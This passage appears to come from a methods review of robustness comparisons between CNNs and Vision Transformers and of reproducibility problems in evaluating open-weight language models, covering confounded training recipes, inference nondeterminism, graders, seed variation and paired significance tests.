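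For attacks that change every pixel slightly, Bai and colleagues trained both networks on attacked images. Under AutoAttack at the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, DeiT-S kept 35.50% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 26.41%. Giving ResNet-50 the Transformer's optimizer made this training collapse, and the strong augmentations made it unstable. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, closed the gap. ResNets normally use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, whereas Transformers use the smooth function GELU. With GELU, ResNet-50 reached 35.51%.

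The paper describes this as training a CNN with the Transformer's recipe, but an activation function is part of the network's design. A better reading is that the architecture did matter, through a component unrelated to self-attention. The two tied networks were also trained with different optimizers and augmentations, so their training was not fully matched.

A gap remained under distribution shift. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for ImageNet-C, where it shows mean corruption error (lower is better). Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures of photographs with those of paintings.

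| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual CNN recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S, its own recipe | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the Transformer's architecture is the key to its advantage and that other training choices have only subtle effects. The claim about training choices seems too strong, because the best ResNet-50 recipe cut the gap by more than half on both ImageNet-C (from 9.9 to 4.3) and Stylized-ImageNet (from 4.7 to 2.2). The remaining gap on ImageNet-A is hard to interpret because that dataset is biased against ResNet-50s.

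Two further experiments support an effect of architecture. In the first, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 to imitate the outputs of a DeiT-S, and vice versa. The ResNet-50 was still much less robust than its teacher, with a corruption error of 54.2, while the DeiT-S was more robust than its teacher, at 49.3. In the second, they attached Transformer layers to part of a small ResNet. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet and 1.1 on ImageNet-A. This suggests that something in the Transformer layers helps, but it may not be self-attention, because the layers contain other components too.

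The tables give one number for each configuration, with no spread across seeds. Jordan's results with ResNet-18s suggest that gaps of four points are too large to be due to seed variation, although he didn't test these three shifts.

### The case against matching

Pinto and colleagues object that matching training recipes can put one architecture at a disadvantage, because the shared recipe was usually developed for the other. To match the CNN's schedule, Bai and colleagues cut DeiT-S's training from 300 epochs to 100 and dropped some of its usual regularization. The resulting model scored about three points below the 79.9% that DeiT-S reaches on ImageNet with its full recipe. Someone choosing a model to deploy would never use that weaker version, so Pinto and colleagues tested each model with its developers' own recipe. They found CNNs that performed as well as the best Transformers.

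Their warning about parameter counts applies here too. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have just over 300 million parameters, but ViT-L/32 needs about 15 billion operations per image and ViT-L/16 needs about 61 billion.

The objection is a strong one, but Bai and colleagues partly answered it by also training both networks for 300 epochs with DeiT's full recipe. DeiT-S then led ResNet-50 by 7.5 on ImageNet-C and 5.6 points on Stylized-ImageNet. This time the recipe put the CNN at a disadvantage. ResNet-50 reached 78.1% accuracy on ImageNet, whereas Wightman and colleagues got about 79.8% from it in 300 epochs with a recipe tuned for it. When Bai and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with the more accurate ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S, DeiT-S's lead shrank to 3.0 on ImageNet-C and 3.2 points on Stylized-ImageNet.

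Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Robust ART*, a much larger matched study. They trained 49 architectures from 15 families for 100 epochs each, with the same schedule and light augmentation. Transformers withstood adversarial attacks better than CNNs of similar size, while CNNs did better on natural changes such as the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

The disagreement about attacks may not be real. These Transformers were not trained against attacks, and neither were the DeiT-S and ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues first compared. DeiT-S was also ahead against very small perturbations, with 22.1% accuracy to ResNet-50's 17.8%, but both fell to 0% at 4/255. The tie appeared only after training on attacked images and the switch to GELU.

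The disagreement about distribution shift probably comes from the training recipe. Vision Transformers overfit ImageNet without strong augmentation, and the shared recipe in *Robust ART* used very little. ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% on ImageNet, while ResNet-50 reached 76.3%. On ImageNet-C, where the score is 100 minus the corruption error, ViT-B/16 scored 30.0 and ResNet-50 scored 41.4. When the researchers trained ViT-B/16 with a recipe designed for Vision Transformers, its ImageNet-C score rose to 41.5, about the same as ResNet-50's.

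Tang and colleagues trained the CNNs with SGD but used AdamW for the transformers, which fail to train with SGD. Even their "aligned" settings therefore differed in optimizer between the two families.

The study also contains a real example of a reversal. The researchers trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining, keeping the other settings the same. The table gives the ImageNet-C scores.

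| | Without ImageNet-21k | With ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 42.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.0 | 50.2 |

The CNN leads by 11.4 without the extra data and trails by 7.5 with it. ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as the CNN, so we can't tell from the table which family is better. But the table does show that the effect of architecture depends on the data, which a study with only one column would have missed.

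### Different questions

The matched studies estimate the effect of architecture under a fixed recipe $r$, $Y(T,r)-Y(C,r)$. This effect can vary with the recipe, so two careful studies can disagree about its sign. A designer who wants to know what self-attention contributes needs this estimate, preferably for several recipes.

Another question is how the architectures compare when each has its best recipe from some set $\mathcal R$ of affordable ones:

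$$
\max_{r\in\mathcal R}Y(T,r)-\max_{r\in\mathcal R}Y(C,r).
$$

To show that one architecture is more robust than another, researchers would have to tune both with equal effort. Pinto and colleagues compared the best models they could download, which approximates equal tuning only if developers have already tuned each architecture well. In the invented example they haven't, so the best available Transformer beats the only available CNN by 6 points, even though the CNN would win by 4 if each were trained with its best recipe.

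The comparison by Pinto and colleagues is suitable for choosing among available checkpoints, but it is misleading if readers attribute the best checkpoint's robustness to its architecture.

### Adjusting for the differences

Training dozens of large networks is expensive, so some researchers test many public checkpoints and try to correct for confounding statistically. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They calculated each model's effective robustness, which is its robustness beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts, using 78 standard models as the baseline. For those 78 models, ordinary accuracy predicts ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly, so changing the architecture added little effective robustness.

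That result is useful but narrow. The standard models ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet, which are both CNNs, so it provides little evidence about Transformers. The adjustment also accounts only for accuracy. Two checkpoints with the same accuracy can differ in data and augmentation, as the ViT-B/16 versions pretrained on LAION-2B and on OpenAI's dataset do. Accuracy also depends partly on the architecture, so the adjustment removes any robustness that a design gains by being more accurate.

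An experiment in the same paper shows why patterns among public models need checking. The most robust public models had been trained on far more data than usual, which suggests that data volume helps. Taori and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, with as little as 1/32 of the images or 125 of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell with less data, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 didn't change. They suggest that diversity or label quality may matter more than volume, or that volume helps only beyond the size of ImageNet, but comparing the public models could not show which explanation is right.

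In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 public models on nine measures, including three kinds of robustness. To compare CNNs with Transformers, they selected a balanced subset, left out CNNs from before 2020, and paired models whose sizes differed by at most a million parameters. Their table lists 46 models for this comparison. Both families averaged 81% accuracy on ImageNet. Each robustness score is accuracy on altered images divided by ordinary accuracy.

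| | CNNs | Transformers | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 0.11 | 0.20 | No |
| Corruptions | 0.62 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Shifted datasets | 0.54 | 0.62 | Yes |

At 81% ordinary accuracy, the corruption scores mean that the models label roughly 50% and 56% of corrupted images correctly. Hesse and colleagues conclude that Transformers consistently outperform CNNs on almost all measures, but they urge caution because they had less control here than in their other comparisons.

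Their own results on pretraining support that caution. Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, 14 CNNs scored 0.60 on shifted datasets and 16 Transformers scored 0.61. With ImageNet-21k training, the CNNs stayed at 0.60 and the Transformers rose to 0.69. The two groups contain different designs and the Transformers are larger on average, but the pattern resembles the reversal in *Robust ART*. Much of the Transformers' advantage in public checkpoints may depend on the larger dataset.

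The study also compared 19 architectures under their usual training and under the A1 recipe of Wightman and colleagues. Corruption robustness fell from 0.50 to 0.06, a drop six times the gap between CNNs and Transformers, but I wouldn't base a conclusion on that figure alone.

A drop that large may point to an evaluation error, because A1 uses heavy augmentation, and Bai and colleagues found that strong augmentation made a ResNet-50 more robust to corruptions.

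### Data volume and model size

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied 36 public models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered images with colour changes, geometric masks, pasted objects and corruptions, and also used ImageNet-R. For each model they calculated the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that the model gets wrong after the change. On its own, a tenfold increase in training data went with a success rate 3.16 points lower. But larger models tend to have more training data, and the correlation between the two was 0.59. With both in one equation, the result was

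$$
\mathrm{ASR}=-0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})+137.67.
$$

The apparent benefit of ten times more data shrank from 3.16 points to 0.46 after accounting for model size. In an ordinary regression, the 2.70-point difference would be the part of the apparent benefit that was due to model size. Dividing 2.70 by 12.53, the gain associated with ten times more parameters, gives 0.215, which means that models with ten times more data had about $10^{0.215}\approx1.6$ times as many parameters.

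The smaller figure may not be the true effect of data, because the equation leaves out architecture, training method and data quality, all of which vary across the 36 models. Zimmerli and colleagues also found that, within a given CLIP architecture, models trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust. That comparison holds the architecture fixed, so it may be better evidence about data than the equation, although the datasets also differ in how carefully their creators filtered them.

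Errors in the records can distort the adjustment too. The study lists a Swin-L as trained on ImageNet-1k alone and cites its good score as evidence that architecture and training procedure can make up for a small dataset. Pinto and colleagues found no such Swin-L in timm. The entry may refer to a later release, or it may omit pretraining on ImageNet-21k, in which case the model would be poor evidence that data volume matters little.

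### What adjustment can't separate

A regression can separate two causes only if they sometimes vary independently. Suppose a study models the score as

$$
Y=a+b\,A+c\,R,
$$

where $A$ is 1 for a Transformer and 0 for a CNN, and $R$ is 1 for the newer recipe and 0 for the older one. If every Transformer in the library has the newer recipe and every CNN the older one, then $A=R$ for every checkpoint and the equation becomes $Y=a+(b+c)A$. The data determine only the sum. With a gap of 6 points, the architecture could contribute all 6 and the recipe nothing, or the architecture could cost 4 and the recipe add 10. Both versions fit equally well, and a thousand more checkpoints of the same two kinds wouldn't change that.

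Zimmerli and colleagues found that the largest model in DINOv2, a self-supervised family, had the lowest attack success rate in their study, 10.3%, and they credit its carefully curated dataset. But all four DINOv2 models in the study use that dataset, and the other models differ from them in both data and training method. The low rate could therefore come from the curation, the training method or both.

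When only a few checkpoints break the link between architecture and training recipe, the estimated effect of architecture depends entirely on them. This is why ConvNeXt, a CNN trained with a Transformer-like recipe, matters so much in the debate. But its design also resembles a Transformer's, including its use of GELU, so even ConvNeXt doesn't isolate the effect of self-attention.

### Related checkpoints

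Standard significance tests assume that observations are independent, but checkpoints often aren't. Four sizes of DINOv2 share a dataset and a training method, so if that training happens to suit a robustness test, all four will do well. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint share even more, including any effect of the pretraining seed.

A standard approximation shows how much this can matter. If $n$ checkpoints come in families of $m$, and scores within a family have a correlation of $\kappa$, the average is only as precise as one from

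$$
n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\kappa}
$$

independent checkpoints. With invented values of 36 checkpoints, families of four and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 14. If the effective number is half the nominal one, a difference that just reaches a p-value of 0.05 should really have one of about 0.16. Hesse and colleagues used t-tests, so their significance levels for CNNs and Transformers are probably too optimistic, though nobody can say by how much without knowing how the models are related.

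Researchers could get more accurate error margins by treating each family as one observation, or by using a statistical model that allows for correlation within families. The comparison would still be confounded, because a whole family can share an advantage unrelated to its architecture.

### A "unified" setup with downloaded models

Rahman and Lee (2023), in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, criticized earlier comparisons as unfair and promised to test 58 models in a unified training setup. According to their methods section, however, they trained only four of the 29 CNNs, four Transformers and apparently one hybrid, and downloaded pretrained weights for most of the rest because training was difficult. Their comparison therefore mixes their own training recipe with those of many other developers.

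The results table may also combine different checkpoints in one row. It lists ConvNeXt at 87.8% on ImageNet and 35.79% on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A figure is exactly what Pinto and colleagues measured for a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1k. The ImageNet figure is higher than the 86.58% they measured for ConvNeXt-XL, a much larger model pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Rahman and Lee probably tested the smaller model and took the ImageNet accuracy from a publication about a larger one. If so, the row exaggerates how much accuracy ConvNeXt loses under the shift.

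### Where the dispute stands

The evidence that Transformers are generally more robust than CNNs is weak. Bai and colleagues provide good evidence for the narrower claim that, with strong augmentation and no extra data, DeiT-S handles corruptions and unusual textures better than a ResNet-50 of similar size. With light augmentation, Tang and colleagues found that CNNs were more robust than Transformers. ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, can be about as robust as strong Transformers. For adversarial attacks, the best-matched comparison is a tie between two small networks.

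Newer studies include more models but don't cover every combination of architecture and training recipe. Hesse and colleagues rely on public checkpoints. The 2025 fine-tuning study by Heuillet and colleagues started from public checkpoints with different pretraining, so it can't show that architecture caused the differences in robustness either.

A more decisive experiment would train a modern CNN such as ConvNeXt and a Transformer with similar compute requirements. It would train each with both families' recipes, with and without ImageNet-21k, and with several seeds. Using three seeds would require 24 training runs. Checkpoint libraries are unlikely to include these combinations because developers mostly upload models that work well, and a comparison of architectures also needs the poor results.

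## What changes when the checkpoints are open-weight language models?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained weights anyone can download. Testing one starts from a checkpoint, as it does with an image classifier, but the output is usually text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 predictions, each depending on all the earlier ones, and someone then has to judge whether the answer is right. Two groups with the same weights therefore have more ways to get different results than they would with a classifier.

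### Settings outside the checkpoint

Anyone repeating a test needs to match at least these settings:

- The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. It normally comes with the checkpoint, but a repository update can change it and leave the weights alone.
- The chat template wraps each question in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.
- The system prompt is an instruction that comes before the conversation, and some templates add one automatically. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, print the prompts they used. The one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tells the model that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud, while the one for two DeepSeek models has no such opening.
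- Decoding settings control how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding, or a temperature of zero, always takes the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures the software draws tokens at random, favouring the likely ones. A limit on answer length matters too, because a model that reaches it may never give a final answer.
- The inference software runs the network, and the numerical precision determines how coarsely it rounds.
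- The grader decides which answers count as correct. It may be a simple rule or another language model.

The chat template alone can change a score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared maths accuracy on 200 questions with and without each model's own template, keeping the wording of the questions the same. The template lowered accuracy for all six models, usually by a large amount. The study then dropped the template, partly for that reason. This is reasonable for measuring what a network can do, but people normally use chat models with the template, so the higher score may not reflect the accuracy they get.

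Decoding settings mattered less in one set of multiple-choice tests. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tried five temperature and top-p settings on four commercial models. Accuracy varied by 0.3 to 1.6 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The wording of the questions seems to matter far more. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reworded benchmark problems while keeping them valid, and tested eight models on three benchmarks. Accuracy under different phrasings spanned 74.7 points on average, and rewording made correct answers wrong more often than it made wrong answers right. This span grows with the number of phrasings tried, as a range over seeds grows with the number of seeds, so it overstates the effect of one ordinary paraphrase. Still, a robustness score from a single wording is weak evidence of how the model handles others.

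### One checkpoint in six programs

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) isolated the effect of inference software by running five open-weight models in Hugging Face's transformers library and in five faster programs. They used the same weights, prompts, greedy decoding and 16-bit precision throughout, processed one question at a time, and applied the chat template themselves so that no program could substitute its own.

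The largest gap, 16.6 points, came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a "reasoning" model that writes out long working before it answers. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, it scored 78.47% in transformers and 61.87% in Ollama, and its final answers differed between the two programs on more than 360 problems. On a safety benchmark that measures how often prompts get past a model's refusals, its score varied by 8.9 points between programs.

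Most of the 16.6-point spread came from one program, Ollama. Without it, the model's GSM8K scores would span 4.9 points. Llama 3.1 8B also scored about ten points lower in Ollama than in transformers. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to default settings that a user could correct and partly to rounding. Drops this large in a single program look more like the effect of defaults than of rounding. All the programs agreed to within a point in six of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

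In 19 of 20 comparisons, the models kept the order they had in transformers. The exception was on GPQA, a science test with 198 questions, where the DeepSeek model beat Qwen3 4B by one question in LMDeploy but trailed it by five in transformers. Readers usually can't check for such effects because machine-learning papers rarely name the inference software, as Pape and colleagues found in a survey of 35,000 papers.

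### How greedy decoding can give two answers

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so one would expect the same model and question to give the same text every time. Often they don't, for the following reasons:

1. The software processes several requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each processing unit on the GPU can compute whole sums by itself. If it is small, the software may split each sum among several units to keep them busy.
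2. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, and with it the rounding. A different GPU model, or a different number of GPUs, can have the same effect.
3. The logits come out slightly different, which can reverse two tokens that are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.
4. The model now reads a text with a different word in it. All its later predictions start from that text, so the two answers can drift apart completely.

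Long answers are more exposed. If each token had an independent chance $p$ of flipping, an answer of $T$ tokens would diverge somewhere with probability

$$
1-(1-p)^T .
$$

If $p$ were 1 in 10,000, for example, the probability would be 0.01% for a single prediction, 10% for a 1,000-token answer and 63% for a 10,000-token answer.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores vary by running four models under 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation, in points, of accuracy with greedy decoding across the setups. AIME'24 is a maths competition with 30 problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones.

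| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract describes the top-left figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. For twelve results to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must differ by at least 17.5 points, which means at least six of the 30 problems. But such a short test exaggerates the practical problem. On MATH500, more than 90% of the same model's answers diverged somewhere in bfloat16, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. Many of the diverging answers must have reached the same result or offset one another in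 the average.

Running everything in 32 bits nearly removed the variation, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference.

### Fixing the order of the additions

Yuan and colleagues give the usual explanation for the changing order: a GPU's parallel units may finish at different times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, disputes this. The operations in a language model's forward pass normally give identical results when repeated on an identical batch. Results vary because the batch changes with the server's load, and users can't see the other requests in it.

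The remedy is to make each operation "batch-invariant", so that it adds up the numbers for a request in the same order however many other requests are present. The operations that need this are normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. For attention, the lab splits each sum into pieces of a fixed size, whereas ordinary software picks the number of pieces to suit the load. For example, the lab always cuts a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232.

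To test the method, the lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The ordinary software produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A grader checking facts would accept both. With the batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 answers were the same. A job that took 26 seconds with the default software took 42 with the improved version.

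vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference programs, now offer modes based on this idea, but those modes don't cover everything. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the logits stayed identical to the last bit when they changed the batch, split the prompt differently, or reused stored calculations. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations they tried passed every test. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. When only the batch changed, they matched in 193 to 256 of 296 comparisons. This is a very strict test, because a changed last bit need not change any token. Vosti, their own program, passed all the tests, and they formally verified its design, but it is slower than the other programs' default modes.

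Batch-invariant operations can also give different results when the number of GPUs sharing a model changes. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, wrote operations whose results stay the same. Other researchers are trying to reduce the slowdown from making output repeatable. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output slowed the whole batch and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding as a faster method, because most standard operations already give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given size.

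### Consistency of refusals

A small numerical change could matter more if it turns a refusal into a harmful answer. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for such flips in three small chat models by changing only how the software batched the prompts. Automated scoring found changes in 0.51% of the safety results and 0.14% of the results on ordinary questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be real, giving a corrected rate of about 0.16%. In some of the others, the scorer had mistaken a reworded refusal for a change in behaviour.

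Kadadekar also reran 55 suspected cases. In ordinary vLLM, 22 flipped again, but none did in its batch-invariant mode, which suggests that the batch caused the flips. Across 15 models, flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39%, with no sign that safety answers were generally more fragile than others. One person did the manual review, so the corrected figure is rough, but batching seems to be a minor source of inconsistent refusals.

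*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports much higher rates when the sampling seed and temperature vary. The average flip rate was 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 7.8% at zero. The study doesn't measure variation between training runs, because these seeds affect only the random choice of tokens. Greedy decoding ignores the sampling seed, so flips at temperature zero should come from the arithmetic or the grader. Kadadekar's manual review gives reason to suspect the grader, though the two studies also used different prompts and definitions.

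### The grader as part of the test

When a language model grades the answers, its weights, prompt and settings are part of the evaluation. *JudgeArena* (2026) packages several benchmarks with a different grader and scoring method from the originals, and warns that its absolute scores aren't comparable with those on the published leaderboards. *CARE-MH* (2026) regraded the same answers about mental health after replacing discontinued graders with newer models, and the scores changed.

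Graders can agree well on a ranking. In *aiXamine* (2026), two open-weight graders scored a large set of safety tests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.985. But a constant difference between two graders' scores doesn't affect their correlation. If one grader gave every model ten points less than the other, the correlation would be 1, and a model that scored 80% with the lenient grader would appear to have lost ten points with the strict one.

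### Comparing two chat models

Developers pretrain a base model to continue text, then make it a chat model by post-training it on example conversations and, usually, with reinforcement learning that rewards preferred answers. Post-training shapes much of what robustness tests of chat models measure, including when the model refuses and how it handles an unusual prompt. Most developers describe these stages only in outline and rarely publish all the conversations, the reward signals, the filtering rules or the number of runs they discarded.

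Comparing two such models therefore means comparing two largely unknown training recipes. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 chat models from several countries with greedy decoding and each model's own template. An audit like this can show that one checkpoint refuses more harmless questions than another, but not whether the cause is the architecture, the pretraining data, the safety examples or an unlucky training run. Kadadekar sorted his 15 models into four types of alignment training and found no link between type and fragility ($p=0.942$), but with so few models and so much hidden variation within each type, this is weak evidence that post-training doesn't matter.

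Comparing successive versions from the same developer doesn't isolate the effect of a single change. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested three generations each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma chat models for truthfulness, fairness and safety. Three of the eight steps from one generation to the next changed the model's size. The other five kept the size the same but combined changes in pretraining data, architecture, tokenizer or template, and instruction tuning. If a newer Qwen refuses more consistently, nobody outside the company can tell which change was responsible.

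### Releases with several seeds

A few releases include enough to separate these causes. The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, come with their training data, code, settings and 154 checkpoints from each run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine complete pretraining runs with new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size including the original. It also provides the data in the order each run used.

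Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$
\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.
$$

By the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. With four options chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so two runs gave the same answer on about 62% of questions. Models this small guess often, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Even so, similar average scores don't mean that two runs have learned the same things.

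Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were clear outliers with sudden spikes in their training loss. Someone who had only one of those checkpoints would have misjudged the training recipe. Because the intermediate checkpoints are public, others can look for where the runs went wrong, or test all ten runs of a size on reworded questions without training anything.

The PolyPythias are base models, so they can't show how much refusals vary with the seed. They are also tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2-7B models trained with different seeds, but their creators never released the checkpoints.

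### Seeds in fine-tuning

Seed experiments on larger models usually repeat only the fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and repeated the training with three different seeds. On a 1,000-question Greek test with greedy decoding, the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been inferring from single runs.

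They call this training variance roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points that a test of this size implies. "Twice" compares spreads in points, not statistical variances. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 between seeds, so the variance between seeds would be about six times the sampling variance. But a spread estimated from only three runs is very imprecise, and the 95% interval for the 4.4 is 2.3 to 27.7.

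All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was similar in length, at 132 to 152 words. But the low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and it did much worse on logic. So the seed seems to have affected both how reliably the model followed an instruction and how well it reasoned. The experiment covers only one model and one fine-tuning setup, and two good runs and one bad one could also mean that training occasionally fails, rather than that scores vary steadily across seeds.

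Other fine-tuning setups are much more stable. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), three runs each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on a baseline method had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points on tests of knowledge, maths and programming. Older, smaller models can be far less stable. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with ten seeds, and accuracy on one dataset averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the spread over five seeds differed greatly between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2) on the least stable one.

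These experiments measured ordinary task performance, and the Greek study also tracked language and answer format. They don't show how much robustness to paraphrase or refusal consistency varies between fine-tuning runs. The 100 BERT models, which gave similar results on ordinary sentences but different results when nouns were swapped, suggest that these properties could vary more than task performance does.

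### Models behind a provider's service

Many of the most capable language models are available only through a company's website or API. Users only send and receive text, while the provider controls the weights, the inference software, the batching and perhaps a hidden system prompt. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* reports that even two routes to the same company's models can give different benchmark scores.

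The provider of a hosted model can also replace or withdraw it. *CARE-MH* repeated several mental-health benchmarks and closely matched the published results for one of them, but its results for another, MentalBench, deviated from the published ones. According to the study, this is likely because the available versions of the models now behave differently from the versions originally tested. A researcher who has saved the exact revision of downloadable weights can rule out that explanation, but only the provider can do so for a hosted model.

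A study of open-weight models has the same weakness if it relies on a hosted grader. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses a 2023 version of GPT-4 as its default grader, so reproducing its published scores depends on OpenAI keeping that version available. Open-weight graders like the two in *aiXamine* avoid this dependence.

*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, advises researchers to date and save their runs and to rerun the test whenever a provider changes the model. Saved answers let others check the grading even if the model is no longer available, but they can't show how the model would have answered a reworded question.

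## How large must a difference be, and what must a study report, before others can rely on it?

Suppose two public checkpoints score 40.6% and 40.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50,900 images. The first checkpoint is certainly more accurate on those images, because it gets about 305 more of them right. Someone who wants to use one of the checkpoints on other drawings needs to know whether the 0.6-point gap would persist there. Someone choosing a training recipe also needs to know whether the gap would persist after new training runs, which takes stronger evidence.

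### Do the files differ?

Both models labelled the same images, so the test should compare them image by image. Images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. Let $b$ be the share that only the first model gets right, $c$ the share that only the second gets right, and $n$ the number of images. The gap is $d=b-c$, and its paired standard error is

$$
\mathrm{SE}_{\text{files}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-d^2}{n}}.
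$$

Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the images, so that $b$ is 10.3% and $c$ is 9.7%. The standard error is 0.20 points. Dividing the gap by it gives $z\approx3.0$, above the 1.96 that researchers usually require for significance at the 5% level. The files very probably differ in accuracy on drawings of this kind. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired right-or-wrong answers, gives practically the same result.

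The two accuracies alone wouldn't have been enough to judge whether the difference was significant. A reader who treated them as coming from separate sets of images would get a standard error of 0.31 points and a $z$ of 1.95, just short of significance. The share of images on which exactly one model is right could be anywhere from 0.6% to 80.6%, so the paired standard error could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.40 points. Per-image predictions are needed to calculate both exactly.

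*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) applied paired tests to real checkpoints. The classifiers view a whole picture at low resolution and then zoom in on up to four parts. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, one version was 0.21 points less accurate than another, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.40. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.032, which rose to 0.064 after a correction for making two comparisons. The width of the interval implies that exactly one of the two models was right on only about 5% of the images, which is why such a small gap came close to significance.

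The correction matters more in a large library study. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so without the correction, about four pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all 13 models were equally accurate.

### Do the recipes differ?

A new training run would change the true accuracy of each model, so a claim about recipes has to allow for that too. If $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations of true accuracy between runs of the two recipes, the standard error becomes

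$$
\mathrm{SE}_{\text{recipes}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{files}}^2+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2}.
$$

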